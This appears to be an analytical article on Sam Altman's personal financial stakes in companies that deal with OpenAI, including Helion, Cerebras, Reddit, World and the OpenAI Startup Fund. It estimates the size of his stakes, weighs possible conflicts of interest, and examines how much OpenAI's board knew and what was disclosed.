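Financial disclosures in the Musk case put Altman's Helion stake at about $1.65 billion at the end of 2025. (Reuters rounded it to $1.7 billion.) The company's most recent valuation then was $5.425 billion, which gives

1.65 ÷ 5.425 ≈ 30.4 percent

Altman confirmed in court that he owned roughly one-third of Helion. A full third would have been worth about $1.8 billion at that valuation, so either "one-third" was approximate or the disclosed value assumed a somewhat lower share price than the newest investors had paid. Such discounts are common because the newest investors often get shares with extra rights. The calculations below use 30.4 percent as his stake.

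If the value of Helion had risen to $35 billion and Altman's percentage had not changed, his stake would have been worth about $10.6 billion. But a company that raises money normally issues new shares, and everyone else then owns a smaller fraction of it. This is called dilution. If the $35 billion included OpenAI's money,

new percentage = 30.4 × (1 − 0.5 ÷ 35) ≈ 30.0 percent

and the stake would have been worth about $10.5 billion. This assumes that OpenAI's $500 million was the entire round, that Altman neither bought nor sold, that Helion issued no other shares, and that all shares were worth the same. A larger round would have diluted him more.

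Helion did raise money from other investors a few months later. Helion (2026) announced on 4 June that it had raised $465 million at a post-money valuation of $15.5 billion, in a round led by the investment firm Thrive Capital. The list of investors did not include Altman. On the same assumptions, the round would have reduced his percentage stake by 3 percent of its previous size.

| Helion's valuation | Altman's share | Value of his stake on paper |
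|---|---|---|
| $5.425 billion (January 2025) | 30.4 percent | $1.65 billion |
| $15.5 billion (June 2026) | 29.5 percent | $4.6 billion |
| $35 billion (reported proposal) | 30.0 percent | $10.5 billion |

A $500 million investment by OpenAI would have raised the paper value of Altman's stake by almost $9 billion. A valuation applies the price of new shares to all existing shares, so the price OpenAI would have paid for just 1.4 percent of Helion would also have set the value of Altman's 30 percent.

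Altman's $9 billion gain would have been entirely on paper. OpenAI's money would have gone to Helion to build machines, and Altman would have needed a buyer for his shares to turn his gain into cash. Nobody had offered $10.5 billion for a large minority stake in a company without revenue, and the price would probably have collapsed if he had tried to sell it all at once. If Helion's technology fails, the shares could become worthless.

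The June round can be used to estimate how much the proposal would have transferred to Altman. At the June valuation, 1.4 percent of Helion was worth about $220 million. If that was a fair price, OpenAI would have overpaid by about $280 million, and Altman's 30 percent share of the overpayment would have been about $84 million. That is less than a hundredth of his paper gain, but still a large benefit to get from an organisation whose interests he is supposed to put first. The estimate is crude because the two prices were set at different times, and the March agreement may have made Helion more valuable. OpenAI might also have got something else for its money, such as a guaranteed supply of power.

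A paper gain can still be useful. An owner can sometimes borrow against private shares, and a company with a high valuation can raise its next round by selling a smaller stake. The House committee has said it is concerned about this kind of inflated valuation.

The exact size of the stake could also matter for the federal tax on excess benefits, which can apply to a company if insiders together hold more than 35 percent of its votes. Altman's shares alone probably fall short of that, but Brockman, who was a director until November 2023, also owns part of Helion. If their combined votes had passed 35 percent, Helion itself could have owed tax on an overpayment by the charity.

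### Does OpenAI need Helion, or does Helion need OpenAI?

OpenAI clearly needs electricity, and Altman testified that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time there securing energy and computing resources. Other large technology companies have the same need. Lamba reported that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have all made deals with nuclear or fusion companies. Google has agreed to buy 200 megawatts from Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a rival of Helion, so a company can be interested in fusion without its chief executive owning shares in a fusion company.

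The form of the agreements also helps OpenAI's case. A right to buy power costs little to hold if OpenAI pays only when the power arrives. OpenAI would be among the first customers to receive power if Helion succeeds. If Helion fails, OpenAI will have lost some staff time and will have to find electricity elsewhere, as it must in the meantime anyway.

The quantities are harder to defend. OpenAI's 5 gigawatts would be 100 times what Helion has promised Microsoft, and 25 times what Google has agreed to buy from Commonwealth. If those 5 gigawatts were 12.5 percent of Helion's production in 2030, the company would need to produce 40 gigawatts about two years after it hopes to switch on its first plant. A board could reasonably sign such a deal as a cheap bet, but would be mistaken to count on that electricity when planning data centres for 2030.

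Helion's Polaris prototype became the first privately funded fusion machine to run on deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and reached temperatures above 150 million degrees Celsius. Blum (2026), in *Sam Altman's fusion startup Helion Energy hits 150 million degree plasma temperature*, described that temperature as a milestone that could bring first power to the grid in 2028. However, Axios noted in March that no private company had reached scientific breakeven, a key step towards getting more energy out of the process than it consumes. John Slough, the co-founder whose research produced Helion's core technology, left in 2018 over scientific and ethical disagreements about the company's engineering direction, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

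Neuhauser (2026) reported in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* on 8 September 2026 that Helion was hedging on how soon it would sell electricity. A week later, Helion added $35 million to its June funding round, bringing it to $500 million. Stiffler (2026) described uncertainty over the Microsoft timeline in *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*.

An agreement with OpenAI could raise Helion's value whether or not fusion works. Helion has no revenue, so investors must estimate its future sales, and a large customer raises their estimates. If the agreement led investors to value Helion 10 percent higher, Altman's stake would gain roughly $400 million at the June valuation, even if OpenAI never bought any electricity. His point that OpenAI has bought no power therefore answers only part of the criticism. It shows that OpenAI has not overpaid for electricity,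 but the agreement can raise the value of his shares before Helion produces any.

OpenAI did not necessarily lose anything. If investors overvalue Helion because of the agreement, they bear the immediate cost. OpenAI loses if it gave away the use of its name when it could have sold it. A customer whose name can add hundreds of millions of dollars to a supplier's value has the leverage to ask for a lower price or free shares in exchange for signing, and an OpenAI negotiator with no reason to please Altman would have asked. The terms of the two agreements would show whether anyone did, and whether OpenAI first compared Helion with Commonwealth or other suppliers.

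The timing of Helion's rise in value is consistent with the suspicion but does not prove it. Helion's valuation nearly tripled between January 2025 and June 2026, and the March agreement came shortly before the June funding round. But the Polaris results also came in that period, and Mathur (2026), in *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*, linked the financing to surging demand for electricity from AI data centres. That demand would have raised the value of a promising power company with or without OpenAI. Helion's announcement of the June round does not mention OpenAI.

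The June investors were not complete outsiders either. Two of them, Thrive and SoftBank, had bought OpenAI shares from its employees in October 2025, according to *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX* (Ghaffary, 2025), and had good reasons to stay on friendly terms with Altman. Still, they were risking their own money, and the price they accepted was less than half of what he had reportedly asked OpenAI to pay. That is the best available evidence that the $35 billion valuation was too high and that OpenAI was right to refuse it.

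In October 2026, Helion lined up a possible federal award of up to $175 million to develop chips that can handle the large electrical pulses in its fusion machines, according to *Fusion startup Helion lines up potential $175M CHIPS award* (Stiffler, 2026). EconoTimes' *Helion Seeks Up to $175 Million in Federal Chip Funding* (2026) reported that the US government would get a minority stake and Helion would add $50 million of private money. The award still needed a final agreement. It would make Helion somewhat less dependent on OpenAI's support, and would dilute Altman's stake a little further if the government receives new shares.

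### Exowatt and Oklo

Altman has backed other energy companies. In 2024 he was among the investors who put $20 million into Exowatt, a solar startup (Sloan, 2024, *OpenAI's Sam Altman is funding a green-energy moonshot*). His role was much larger at Oklo, which is developing small fission reactors that split atoms, as today's nuclear plants do. In July 2023 Oklo announced that it would go public through Altman's special-purpose acquisition company, a shell company that raises money from stock-market investors and then merges with a private business, giving it a stock-market listing without a conventional share sale.

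Altman chaired Oklo's board until April 2025. The Next Web reported that he stepped down to "avoid conflict of interest" and to leave Oklo free to pursue energy deals with OpenAI. Neither Oklo nor Exowatt is on the list of nine companies from the Musk trial, which suggests that neither had done business with OpenAI by then.

Altman's departures from Oklo and Helion followed a different order of events, although The Next Web called the Helion departure "an identical pattern". He appears to have left Oklo before it had any deal with OpenAI. He stayed on as Helion's chairman for more than three years after he first recommended the company to OpenAI's board, and he was still chairman when the two companies signed their 2024 agreement.

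Because Oklo was publicly listed, it would have had to disclose a large contract with OpenAI in its public filings while Altman was its chairman. Helion is private and had no such obligation.

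## Altman's chip, identity, data and other investments

On 12 May 2026, Molo showed the court a document listing Altman's stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, at their fair market value on 31 December 2025. Helion makes up about two-thirds of the total. Reuters reported values for four of the stakes, which add up to about $2.5 billion. Altman had already sold his shares in a fifth company, Reddit, by the end of 2025.

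| Company | Altman's stake at the end of 2025 | Dealing with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Helion (fusion power) | About $1.65 billion | Agreements on buying future electricity |
| Stripe (payments) | $633 million | Handles payments for ChatGPT |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-ageing drugs) | $258 million | Joint research on redesigning proteins |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million | Computing contract worth more than $20 billion |
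| Reddit (online forums) | Sold | Licence to use Reddit's content, 2024 |
| Software Applications (AI software for the Mac) | Not reported | OpenAI bought the company in October 2025 |
| Formation Bio, formerly Trialspark (drug development) | Not reported | AI tools, jointly with the drugmaker Sanofi |
| Humane (AI devices) | Not reported | Used OpenAI's models in its wearable AI Pin |
| Lattice (staff-management software) | Not reported | Not reported |

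"Business with OpenAI" is a loose category that includes both a payment processor and a company that OpenAI bought. The values of the private companies are estimates, because their shares don't trade on an exchange. No court has decided whether any of these dealings was improper. Musk's suit failed on the statute of limitations without a ruling on the merits, according to The National Law Review.

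Altman's portfolio is much wider than the court's list of nine. The Wall Street Journal estimated in 2024 that he had investments in hundreds of startups, worth at least $2.8 billion, according to Quartz. In June 2026 the Journal found that at least ten of his companies had deals with OpenAI or were discussing them, according to 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026). This Chinese summary of the Journal's reporting is hostile to Altman, but its count is consistent with the court's list.

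### Rain AI and the 2023 chip venture

In 2019 OpenAI signed a letter of intent to spend $51 million on chips from Rain AI, a San Francisco startup whose designs imitate how the brain works. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive at the time, personally invested more than $1 million in Rain. Data Center Dynamics, citing Wired, reported that OpenAI would pay only once the chips were available. DailyAI (2023) reported that the letter was nonbinding.

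The letter was still useful to Rain. When the company raised $33 million in April 2022, its deal documents listed Altman's investment and the OpenAI letter as reasons to back it, The Decoder reported. Critics suspect Helion benefited in the same way, but the evidence is stronger for Rain because its pitch to investors was in writing.

OpenAI probably never bought Rain's chips. Rain told investors that it might ship the first ones in October 2024, but Rain is not on the court's list of companies that had done business with OpenAI. Altman might have sold his Rain shares before the end of 2025, but that alone wouldn't explain the omission, since the list includes Reddit.

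Press reports in 2023 said that Altman, in the weeks before the board dismissed him, was trying to raise tens of billions of dollars in the Middle East for a chip venture, code-named Tigris, that would compete with Nvidia. The reports did not make clear how much of the venture would belong to OpenAI and how much to Altman or outside investors. A chip subsidiary of OpenAI would have raised no personal conflict for him, but a separate company in which he held shares would have wanted OpenAI as its first big customer. No such company launched, and OpenAI later began designing its own chip with Broadcom.

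Some of the directors who voted to remove Altman thought they knew too little about his investments to judge how he might gain from OpenAI's deals. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) attributes this to the Journal. If this is accurate, disclosure had failed, and a board can't ask a director to sit out a decision because of an interest it doesn't know about.

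### Cerebras: a very large contract and a very small stake

Cerebras makes each of its chips from a whole silicon wafer, while other manufacturers cut a wafer into many chips. Keeping so much memory and computation on one piece of silicon lets AI models answer faster. On 14 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would add 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing capacity in stages through 2028.

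Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) put the contract at more than $10 billion, citing people familiar with it, and Molo questioned Altman about a $10 billion deal. In the prospectus for its May 2026 stock-market listing, Cerebras valued the deal at more than $20 billion for the same 750 megawatts. The higher figure is safer to use because a company can be sued for misstatements in a prospectus. At that value, the contract was worth about 39 times Cerebras's 2025 revenue of $510 million.

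Altman first invested in Cerebras in 2017, according to Fahrutdinov's *Sam Altman made tens of millions of dollars on OpenAI partner's IPO*. Cerebras (2026) says it began meeting frequently with OpenAI's staff that same year. Court documents showed that Altman owned 89,373 shares. They were worth $16.5 million at the listing price of $185, about five times their value at the end of 2025. Trading opened at $350 on 14 May. Newcomer calculated that by the close, Altman's shares were worth about $27.6 million and Brockman's roughly 78,000 shares about $24 million.

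The larger a contract is, the more money OpenAI could lose on bad terms. Altman's share of that money would depend on how much of the supplier he owns.

Cerebras entered the market at a value of nearly $95 billion, according to 杨, in *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴”*, so Altman owned about 0.03 percent of it. If OpenAI overpaid each supplier by $100 million, his share would be

Cerebras: 0.00029 × $100 million ≈ $29,000

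Helion: 0.30 × $100 million ≈ $30 million

OpenAI has committed more than $20 billion to Cerebras and has bought no electricity from Helion, but Altman has far more money at stake in Helion. Forbes estimated his wealth at $4 billion around the time of the trial. At the end of 2025, his Cerebras shares were worth less than 0.1 percent of that amount. His Helion shares were worth about 40 percent, or about a thousand times as much as his Cerebras shares.

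US disclosure rules for listed companies make a similar distinction. A company generally need not report a supplier contract as a related-party transaction if an insider's only tie to the supplier is a shareholding and the company's insiders together own less than 10 percent of the supplier. Once OpenAI is listed, Altman's stake in Cerebras would be far below 10 percent and his stake in Helion far above it.

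As with Helion, this arithmetic leaves out any rise in the supplier's value caused by the contract. Cerebras was in talks in January to raise money at a valuation of $22 billion, according to Dataconomy, and four months later the market valued it at more than four times as much. Altman's shares gained about $24 million between the end of December and the close of the first day's trading, which is over 300 times his annual salary at OpenAI. Rising demand for AI chips accounts for some of the increase, but an order worth 39 years of sales very likely contributed too.

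OpenAI stood to gain far more from Cerebras than Altman did. It lent Cerebras $1 billion and received rights to shares that could give it about 10 percent of the company, according to Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026). The loan unlocked about a sixth of those shares, and roughly another sixth depended on Cerebras keeping its market value at $40 billion. On the first day of trading, the full 10 percent would have been worth about $9.5 billion, before subtracting anything OpenAI has to pay for the shares. That is more than 300 times the value of Altman's holding. These rights are decent evidence that OpenAI bargained hard with Cerebras, and the known terms of the Helion agreements include nothing similar.

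A later decision by OpenAI also counts against the idea that it favours Cerebras for Altman's sake. In September 2026 it used Nvidia's chips instead of Cerebras's for the fastest version of its GPT-6.1 Sol model. 杨 reported that Cerebras shares fell 20 percent in a week, to their lowest level since the listing. Altman then wrote on X that Cerebras was a "close partner". On the next trading day, 5 October, the shares rose by as much as 9.5 percent, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Called Cerebras a 'Close Partner.' Its Stock Surged* (2026).

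If Altman still owned his shares, that post made him money, though probably a modest amount. At the listing price, a 9.5 percent rise on 89,373 shares is worth about $1.6 million. He also had a legitimate reason to reassure the market, because OpenAI depends on Cerebras and has rights to its stock. Boards don't vote on a chief executive's posts, so recusal can't deal with this kind of conflict. The usual remedies are to sell the shares or disclose them in the post.

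### World and proof of personhood

World is a system for proving online that a user is a real and unique human, often called proof of personhood. It launched as Worldcoin in July 2023 and took its present name in October 2024. Tools for Humanity develops it. Altman is the company's chairman and co-founded it in 2019 with Alex Blania, the chief executive, and Max Novendstern.

To join, a person looks into a metal sphere called the Orb, which photographs their irises and converts the pattern into a numerical code. If the code doesn't match anyone already registered, the person receives a World ID. Without giving their name, they can use it to show a website that they are human and have signed up only once. In many countries, new members also receive some of the project's cryptocurrency, WLD. The project's white paper set aside a quarter of all WLD for Tools for Humanity, its staff and its investors,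 but it doesn't give a figure for Altman personally.

Neither World nor Tools for Humanity is on the court's list, which suggests that they had done no business with OpenAI by then, or at least none of the kind the document covered. But Blania said in April 2024 that he wanted to work with OpenAI, and in January 2026 Forbes reported that a team at OpenAI was building a social network and had considered using either Apple's Face ID or World's Orb to keep out bots. If OpenAI chose the Orb, Altman would be chairman of the supplier and chief executive of the customer, as he was with Helion in 2024.

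Critics often argue more broadly that Altman profits from a problem he helped to cause, even without a deal between OpenAI and World. They reason that OpenAI's models make it easy to produce convincing fake people, so websites need a way to tell humans from machines, which World offers.

The argument is right about the incentive, but it describes a business opportunity more than a conflict of interest. Many other companies make models that can imitate people, some of them free to download, so OpenAI could do little to reduce demand for World by holding back its own. A conflict requires a decision on which OpenAI's interests and World's could differ, such as the choice of an identity supplier or, less obviously, whether OpenAI should make its own output easy to detect. Reliable detection would reduce websites' need for iris scans. A director with a large holding of WLD should disclose it before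 the board discusses either decision.

### Reddit's data

Altman first invested in the discussion site Reddit in 2014, before OpenAI was founded, and was briefly Reddit's interim chief executive that year. Before Reddit's stock-market listing in March 2024, he was its third-largest shareholder, with 8.7 percent, according to *Sam Altman is set to be one of the biggest winners* (Robison, 2024).

Two months after the listing, on 16 May 2024, Reddit and OpenAI announced a partnership. OpenAI got live access to Reddit's posts for use in ChatGPT and other products, and agreed to become an advertising partner. Reddit could use OpenAI's models to build new features. GeekWire reported from the trial that the data deal was worth $200 million.

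OpenAI (2024) ended its announcement of the Reddit partnership by disclosing that Altman was a Reddit shareholder and that the partnership "was led by OpenAI's COO", Brad Lightcap, "and approved by its independent Board of Directors". A reader would naturally conclude that Altman was not involved.

Altman gave a different account when he testified two years later, and did not deny taking part when Molo accused him of an "obvious conflict" in spearheading the negotiations. According to GeekWire, he said the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to join because he had the most context. "We decided that the board would approve any final terms," he told the court. "I had other people in the room with me." He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

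Both accounts can be true if Lightcap led the talks and Altman joined them. But the 2024 disclosure left out Altman's participation, which mattered most to anyone assessing the conflict. If Reddit was the party threatening to sue, as seems likely, Altman was negotiating for OpenAI against a company in which he held shares worth more than $600 million.

The board's approval probably still protects the deal under Delaware law. The directors knew about Altman's Reddit shares, which were public, and had asked him to take part in the talks. They had some reason to ask, since a former chief executive of Reddit presumably understood what the company wanted. However, a negotiator shapes the terms long before a board sees them. Directors can reject a finished agreement, but they can't easily tell whether somebody else would have got a better one.

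Some evidence suggests that the price was reasonable. Google had reportedly agreed a few months earlier to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for similar access. If OpenAI's $200 million covered three years, the company paid a similar rate, about $67 million a year. If it covered two years, OpenAI paid $100 million a year, far more than Google.

Altman's direct share of the payment was fairly small. At 8.7 percent, his part of $200 million would be about $17 million before Reddit's costs. The effect on the share price was potentially larger. Reddit closed at $56.38 on the day of the announcement, and its shares soared after the news, Fortune (2024) reported. He held about 12.2 million shares, so every 10 percent on the price was worth

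12.2 million × $5.64 ≈ $69 million

By the end of October the shares had reached $114, which made Altman's stake worth about $1.4 billion. *Sam Altman’s decade-old investment in Reddit is now worth over a billion* (Confino, 2024) attributed the latest jump to strong quarterly results, so most of that gain had causes other than the 2024 agreement. Altman sold his stake before the end of 2025. The sale removed the conflict from any later dealings with Reddit, but he kept whatever the 2024 agreement had added to the price.

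### Stripe and Retro Biosciences

Altman was an early investor in Stripe, which processes online payments. OpenAI has used Stripe to collect payments for ChatGPT subscriptions since 2023, and in September 2025 the two companies introduced a way to buy goods inside ChatGPT. Musk's lawyers raised OpenAI's dealings with Stripe at the trial, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

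Altman's $633 million stake in Stripe was his second-largest holding on the court's list. But investors valued Stripe at roughly $100 billion in 2025, so he owned about 0.6 percent of it. If OpenAI overpaid Stripe by $100 million, his share would be about $600,000. Many internet companies use Stripe, and OpenAI can easily compare its fees with those of rival processors, which makes the conflict less harmful.

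Altman invested $180 million in Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten healthy years to the human lifespan. According to Fortune, he told MIT Technology Review that he had put "all my liquid net worth" into Retro and Helion. By the end of 2025, his Retro stake was worth $258 million, 43 percent more than he had paid.

OpenAI and Retro jointly developed a version of GPT-4 to redesign the proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that the redesigned proteins produced more than 50 times as much of the markers of this change in laboratory tests as the originals. The companies had said in January 2025 that no money changed hands. If so, OpenAI did not overpay Retro, but it still gave Retro its researchers' time and a custom model, which most biotechnology startups could not buy. In return, OpenAI got laboratory tests of its model and a scientific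 result to publicise. Whether the exchange was fair depends on what OpenAI would have asked of a company in which Altman had no shares.

### Merge Labs and Stoke Space

The day after announcing the Cerebras contract, OpenAI said it was investing in Merge Labs, a company Altman had helped start. Merge Labs is developing devices that connect the brain to computers, in competition with Musk's Neuralink. Its seed round raised $252 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Backs Merge Labs in Push Toward Brain-Computer Interfaces* reported that OpenAI led the round but did not disclose how much it invested.

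OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) lists Altman as a co-founder "in a personal capacity". Blania and Sandro Herbig, both from Tools for Humanity, are also co-founders. OpenAI has no known deal with World, but it has financed another company started by the people who run World.

Altman sits on Merge's board but owns no shares in it, according to Business Today. Without shares, he gains nothing directly if OpenAI pays Merge too much, so this is a much weaker financial conflict than Helion. He still owes loyalty to both companies, and OpenAI has agreed to work with Merge on AI models for science. His reason for leaving Helion's board in March 2026 seems to apply to Merge too, whose collaboration with OpenAI had already begun, but he was reportedly still on Merge's board in April.

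OpenAI did not say who had approved the Merge investment, and it did not mention Altman's shares when it announced the Cerebras contract. It had disclosed more three months earlier, when it bought Software Applications, the maker of an AI assistant for the Mac called Sky. OpenAI (2025) said that a fund associated with Altman held a passive investment in the company, named the two executives who had led the purchase, and said that the board's independent transaction and audit committees had approved it. The same committees may well have reviewed the Cerebras and Merge deals, but outsiders can't tell. Disclosure is of limited use to them if OpenAI provides it for a small acquisition but not for a $20 billion contract.

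In the summer of 2025 Altman approached Stoke Space, a rocket maker near Seattle, about OpenAI buying the company or taking a controlling stake, partly to build data centres in space, according to Business Today's summary of the Journal's reporting. Altman's husband had invested in Stoke through the couple's family office. The companies never reached a deal, and after the Journal made enquiries, people close to OpenAI told it that the talks were no longer active. Altman had called data centres in space "ridiculous" that February, which surprised some people involved in the negotiations.

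A completed purchase would have been a sharper conflict than most of the others, because an overpriced acquisition pays shareholders directly, while an overpriced supply contract only raises the value of their shares on paper. The conflict would have existed even though Altman's husband made the investment, because Delaware's test of disinterest covers close family ties. Altman also proposed the deal himself, as he had with Helion in 2022, and abstaining from the final vote does little to address a conflict that begins with choosing which company to approach.

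### Hydrazine and the bank loan

Altman set up Hydrazine, the family office that invested in Stoke, as a venture capital fund in 2012, after selling his first company. Much of the money came from the investor Peter Thiel. Family offices normally publish no accounts, so a list of shares in Altman's own name could miss much of what he owns. A useful disclosure has to cover his funds and his husband's investments as well. If Hydrazine is also the family office in which Brockman received a share in 2017, Brockman may have had an interest in Stoke too.

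Altman has also pledged startup shares to JPMorgan as security for a line of credit and used the borrowed money to make more investments, Business Today reported. For example, if a bank lends 20 percent of the value of pledged shares, an owner with shares worth $1 billion can borrow $200 million. If a contract with OpenAI then raises their value to $1.5 billion, the owner can borrow another $100 million without selling any shares.

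The same loan can also put pressure on him. If the value of those shares fell to $600 million, the borrowing limit would fall to $120 million, and a borrower who had used the full $200 million would have to repay $80 million or pledge more assets. A chief executive in that position would have a personal reason to keep OpenAI from canceling a contract with a company whose shares he had pledged, even if the contract had turned out badly for OpenAI. Directors who review such a contract need to know which shares he has pledged as well as which he owns.

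## Formal control without a profit share: the OpenAI Startup Fund

Altman stood to make money from almost all the interests described so far, but OpenAI says he had no financial interest in the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture capital fund he legally owned until March 2024. His ownership still matters because one of the directors who dismissed him in November 2023 later said Altman had never told the board about it.

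### How a venture fund works

A venture fund pools money to buy shares in young companies. Its limited partners, often pension funds, universities and large companies, supply nearly all the money. Its general partner picks the investments, decides when to sell and signs contracts for the fund. The general partner is also liable for the fund's debts, so it is usually a company rather than a person. Whoever owns that company controls the fund, even if they have put in little or no money.

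Fund managers normally earn an annual fee, often about 2 percent of the money committed, and a share of the profits, usually 20 percent, called carried interest. On a $175 million fund, a 2 percent fee would be $3.5 million a year.

Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024) reported that neither OpenAI nor its nonprofit owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. From outside, the fund looked like a corporate venture arm, and Altman once called it a "corporate venture fund". In a corporate venture arm, a large company invests its own money in startups, so it normally takes the profits and has the final say. The OpenAI Startup Fund also had outside investors, which was unusual for a corporate fund but not unique, and so less odd than its ownership.

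| | Independent venture fund | Corporate venture arm | OpenAI Startup Fund until March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | Outside investors | The company | Microsoft and other outside investors |
| Control | The fund's managers | The company | Altman |
| Manager's share of profits | The fund's managers | Usually the company | Not Altman, according to OpenAI |

### What the filings show

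OpenAI launched the fund in May 2021 with a plan to raise $100 million, according to Coinspeaker's *OpenAI Closes $175 Million Startup Investment Fund*. Ithildin's *OpenAI Startup Fund SPVs*, an anonymous compilation of public filings, dates the legal entities (a management company, a general partner and the fund itself) to July 2021.

On 24 May 2023 Altman filed a Form D, the notice a private fund sends the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) when it raises money. The fund had raised $175.25 million from 14 investors, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI raises $175m in funding to invest in AI start-ups* (2023). *OpenAI Startup Fund*, from the corporate governance newsletter Nongaap, reports that the notice listed Altman as "Manager of the General Partner" and that his ownership appeared in the fund's Form ADV, which investment advisers use to report who owns and controls them.

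The same Form ADV listed 742 beneficial owners of the fund, which is hard to reconcile with 14 investors, though the numbers could both be right if some of the 14 were themselves funds with many members. If any of the 742 were OpenAI directors or staff, they would have had a financial interest in the fund's startups even if Altman had none.

Press reports also disagreed about whether OpenAI had invested in the fund. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Raises $175 Million For Startup Investment Fund* (2023) reported that OpenAI had said at the launch it would put in $100 million. But according to Quartz, the fund's website stated that OpenAI was not an investor. Most likely, OpenAI hoped to raise the $100 million from its partners, and its announcement did not clearly distinguish its own money from theirs.

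OpenAI contributed no cash to the fund, but it lent the fund its name and, at the launch, promised the chosen startups early access to its future systems. A young company might value that access more than the investment. Altman legally controlled the fund, which relied on outside investors' money and OpenAI's reputation.

On 3 April 2023, a filing with California's Secretary of State named Vespers Inc., a company created that day, as manager of the fund's general partner. The name was gone by 16 August. Nongaap suspected that Vespers was a front for transactions Altman did not want traced to him, but admitted that the theory was wild. Nongaap also found that Vespers soon gave its address as a flat in an affordable housing block in Santa Ana, and that its directors looked like one person using several aliases. These details fit a stranger filing false papers better than a plan by Altman, and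 Nongaap notes that many states don't fully check whether the people who sign such papers are genuine.

### The transfer to Ian Hathaway

The fund's ownership became widely known on 15 February 2024, when Axios reported it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that putting the fund in Altman's name had been the easiest way to start quickly, and that OpenAI had always meant the arrangement to be temporary. By then it had lasted more than two years. The spokesperson added that OpenAI might need to re-examine its governance before changing the fund, and that appointing a new board came first.

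Altman rejoined the board that March. A filing dated 29 March then transferred control of the fund to Ian Hathaway, a partner there since 2021. Hathaway had run its programme for young companies and led investments in Harvey (legal software), Cursor (a coding tool) and Ambience Healthcare, according to Inquirer Business' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024), a Reuters report. OpenAI repeated that the old structure was temporary and had involved "no personal investment or financial interest from Sam".

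By then the fund had more than $325 million in gross assets, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*. The investors had committed about $175 million, so the fund's holdings had apparently gained about $150 million in value. On the usual terms, the manager's share of that gain would have been

0.20 × $150 million = $30 million

If Altman had no financial interest, he gave up roughly $30 million on paper, plus several years of fees. That would be unusual for a fund manager, and it supports OpenAI's claim that he was only holding the fund for the company. But OpenAI didn't say in its statement who was entitled to the manager's share instead.

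Control had started to shift before the March filing. The fund also raises money through special-purpose vehicles, which are separate pools for particular investments. The first appears in the SEC's *Form D* (2024) of 2 February, and Hathaway signed for it, according to Ithildin. He also signed for the next five, and Altman's name is on none of the six notices. Ithildin dates the first vehicle to 5 December 2023, about two weeks after Altman's reinstatement, and infers that the crisis prompted the change. The timing is consistent with that, but a fund whose startups are doing well often needs extra pools to keep investing in them.

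The first vehicle raised $10 million. The second began with $15 million from two investors, according to *OpenAI Startup Fund Raises $15M* (2024), and the third raised $5 million. Tech Edition's *How OpenAI is shaping the future with its startup investments* put the total for the first five at $114 million, while Ithildin's figures add up to about $129 million.

Hathaway's fund remained close to OpenAI. A court filing from OpenAI (2025) shows that the fund, its general partner and four of the vehicles were defendants alongside Altman and the company in the Musk lawsuit, and that the same lawyers represented all of them. Clark reported in *Who Could Lead OpenAI's VC Fund?* that OpenAI had been planning a larger second fund and wanted an established investor to run it. According to Everything Startups' *OpenAI Startup Fund*, a directory entry, the second fund had $400 million in August 2026,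 all of it from OpenAI.

That would make the second fund much more like an ordinary corporate venture arm. OpenAI would get the profits and bear the losses. If the fund overpaid for shares in one of Altman's companies, the money would come from OpenAI, not from Microsoft or another outside investor.

### Why was the fund in Altman's name?

Helen Toner was one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman. In a podcast interview in May 2024, she said he had not told the board that he owned the fund, although he kept presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

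Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, gave a more detailed account in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman. In the summer of 2023, a director overheard someone at a dinner party complaining that the fund's profits weren't going to OpenAI's investors. The directors asked questions and eventually learned that Altman owned the fund. OpenAI's executives first told them that he owned it for tax reasons, and later that the fund had been quicker to set up that way and the arrangement was only temporary.

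In his testimony, Altman again attributed the arrangement to the tax consequences that executives with equity in OpenAI would have faced if they had owned the fund.

These explanations are compatible. OpenAI wanted to start quickly, somebody had to own the general partner, and other senior executives held equity that made them unsuitable for tax reasons. Altman held none, so he was the convenient choice. This would also explain the spokesperson's remark to Axios that "our structure" had made his name the easiest to use.

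But the tax explanation only covers why the owner was Altman rather than another executive. It doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't own the general partner through a subsidiary, as companies with venture arms commonly do, though there may have been a good reason, such as keeping the fund's liabilities away from a charity. It's also unclear why Hathaway, who was already a partner in 2021, couldn't have been the owner from the start. Tax rules also wouldn't have prevented Altman from telling the directors that he was the owner.

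Toner can't say from her own experience what Altman told the directors earlier in 2021, because she joined the board that September, after OpenAI had announced the fund and the legal entities existed. However, D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley were already on the board in 2021, and both voted with her to remove him. If he had explained the ownership to them at the time, they probably wouldn't have needed months of questions to discover it in 2023.

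Altman's name was in public SEC filings, which he could also cite in his defence, but this defence is weak. Directors who believed that the OpenAI Startup Fund belonged to OpenAI had no reason to search those filings for another owner, and a director with an outside role is supposed to tell the board about it without being asked.

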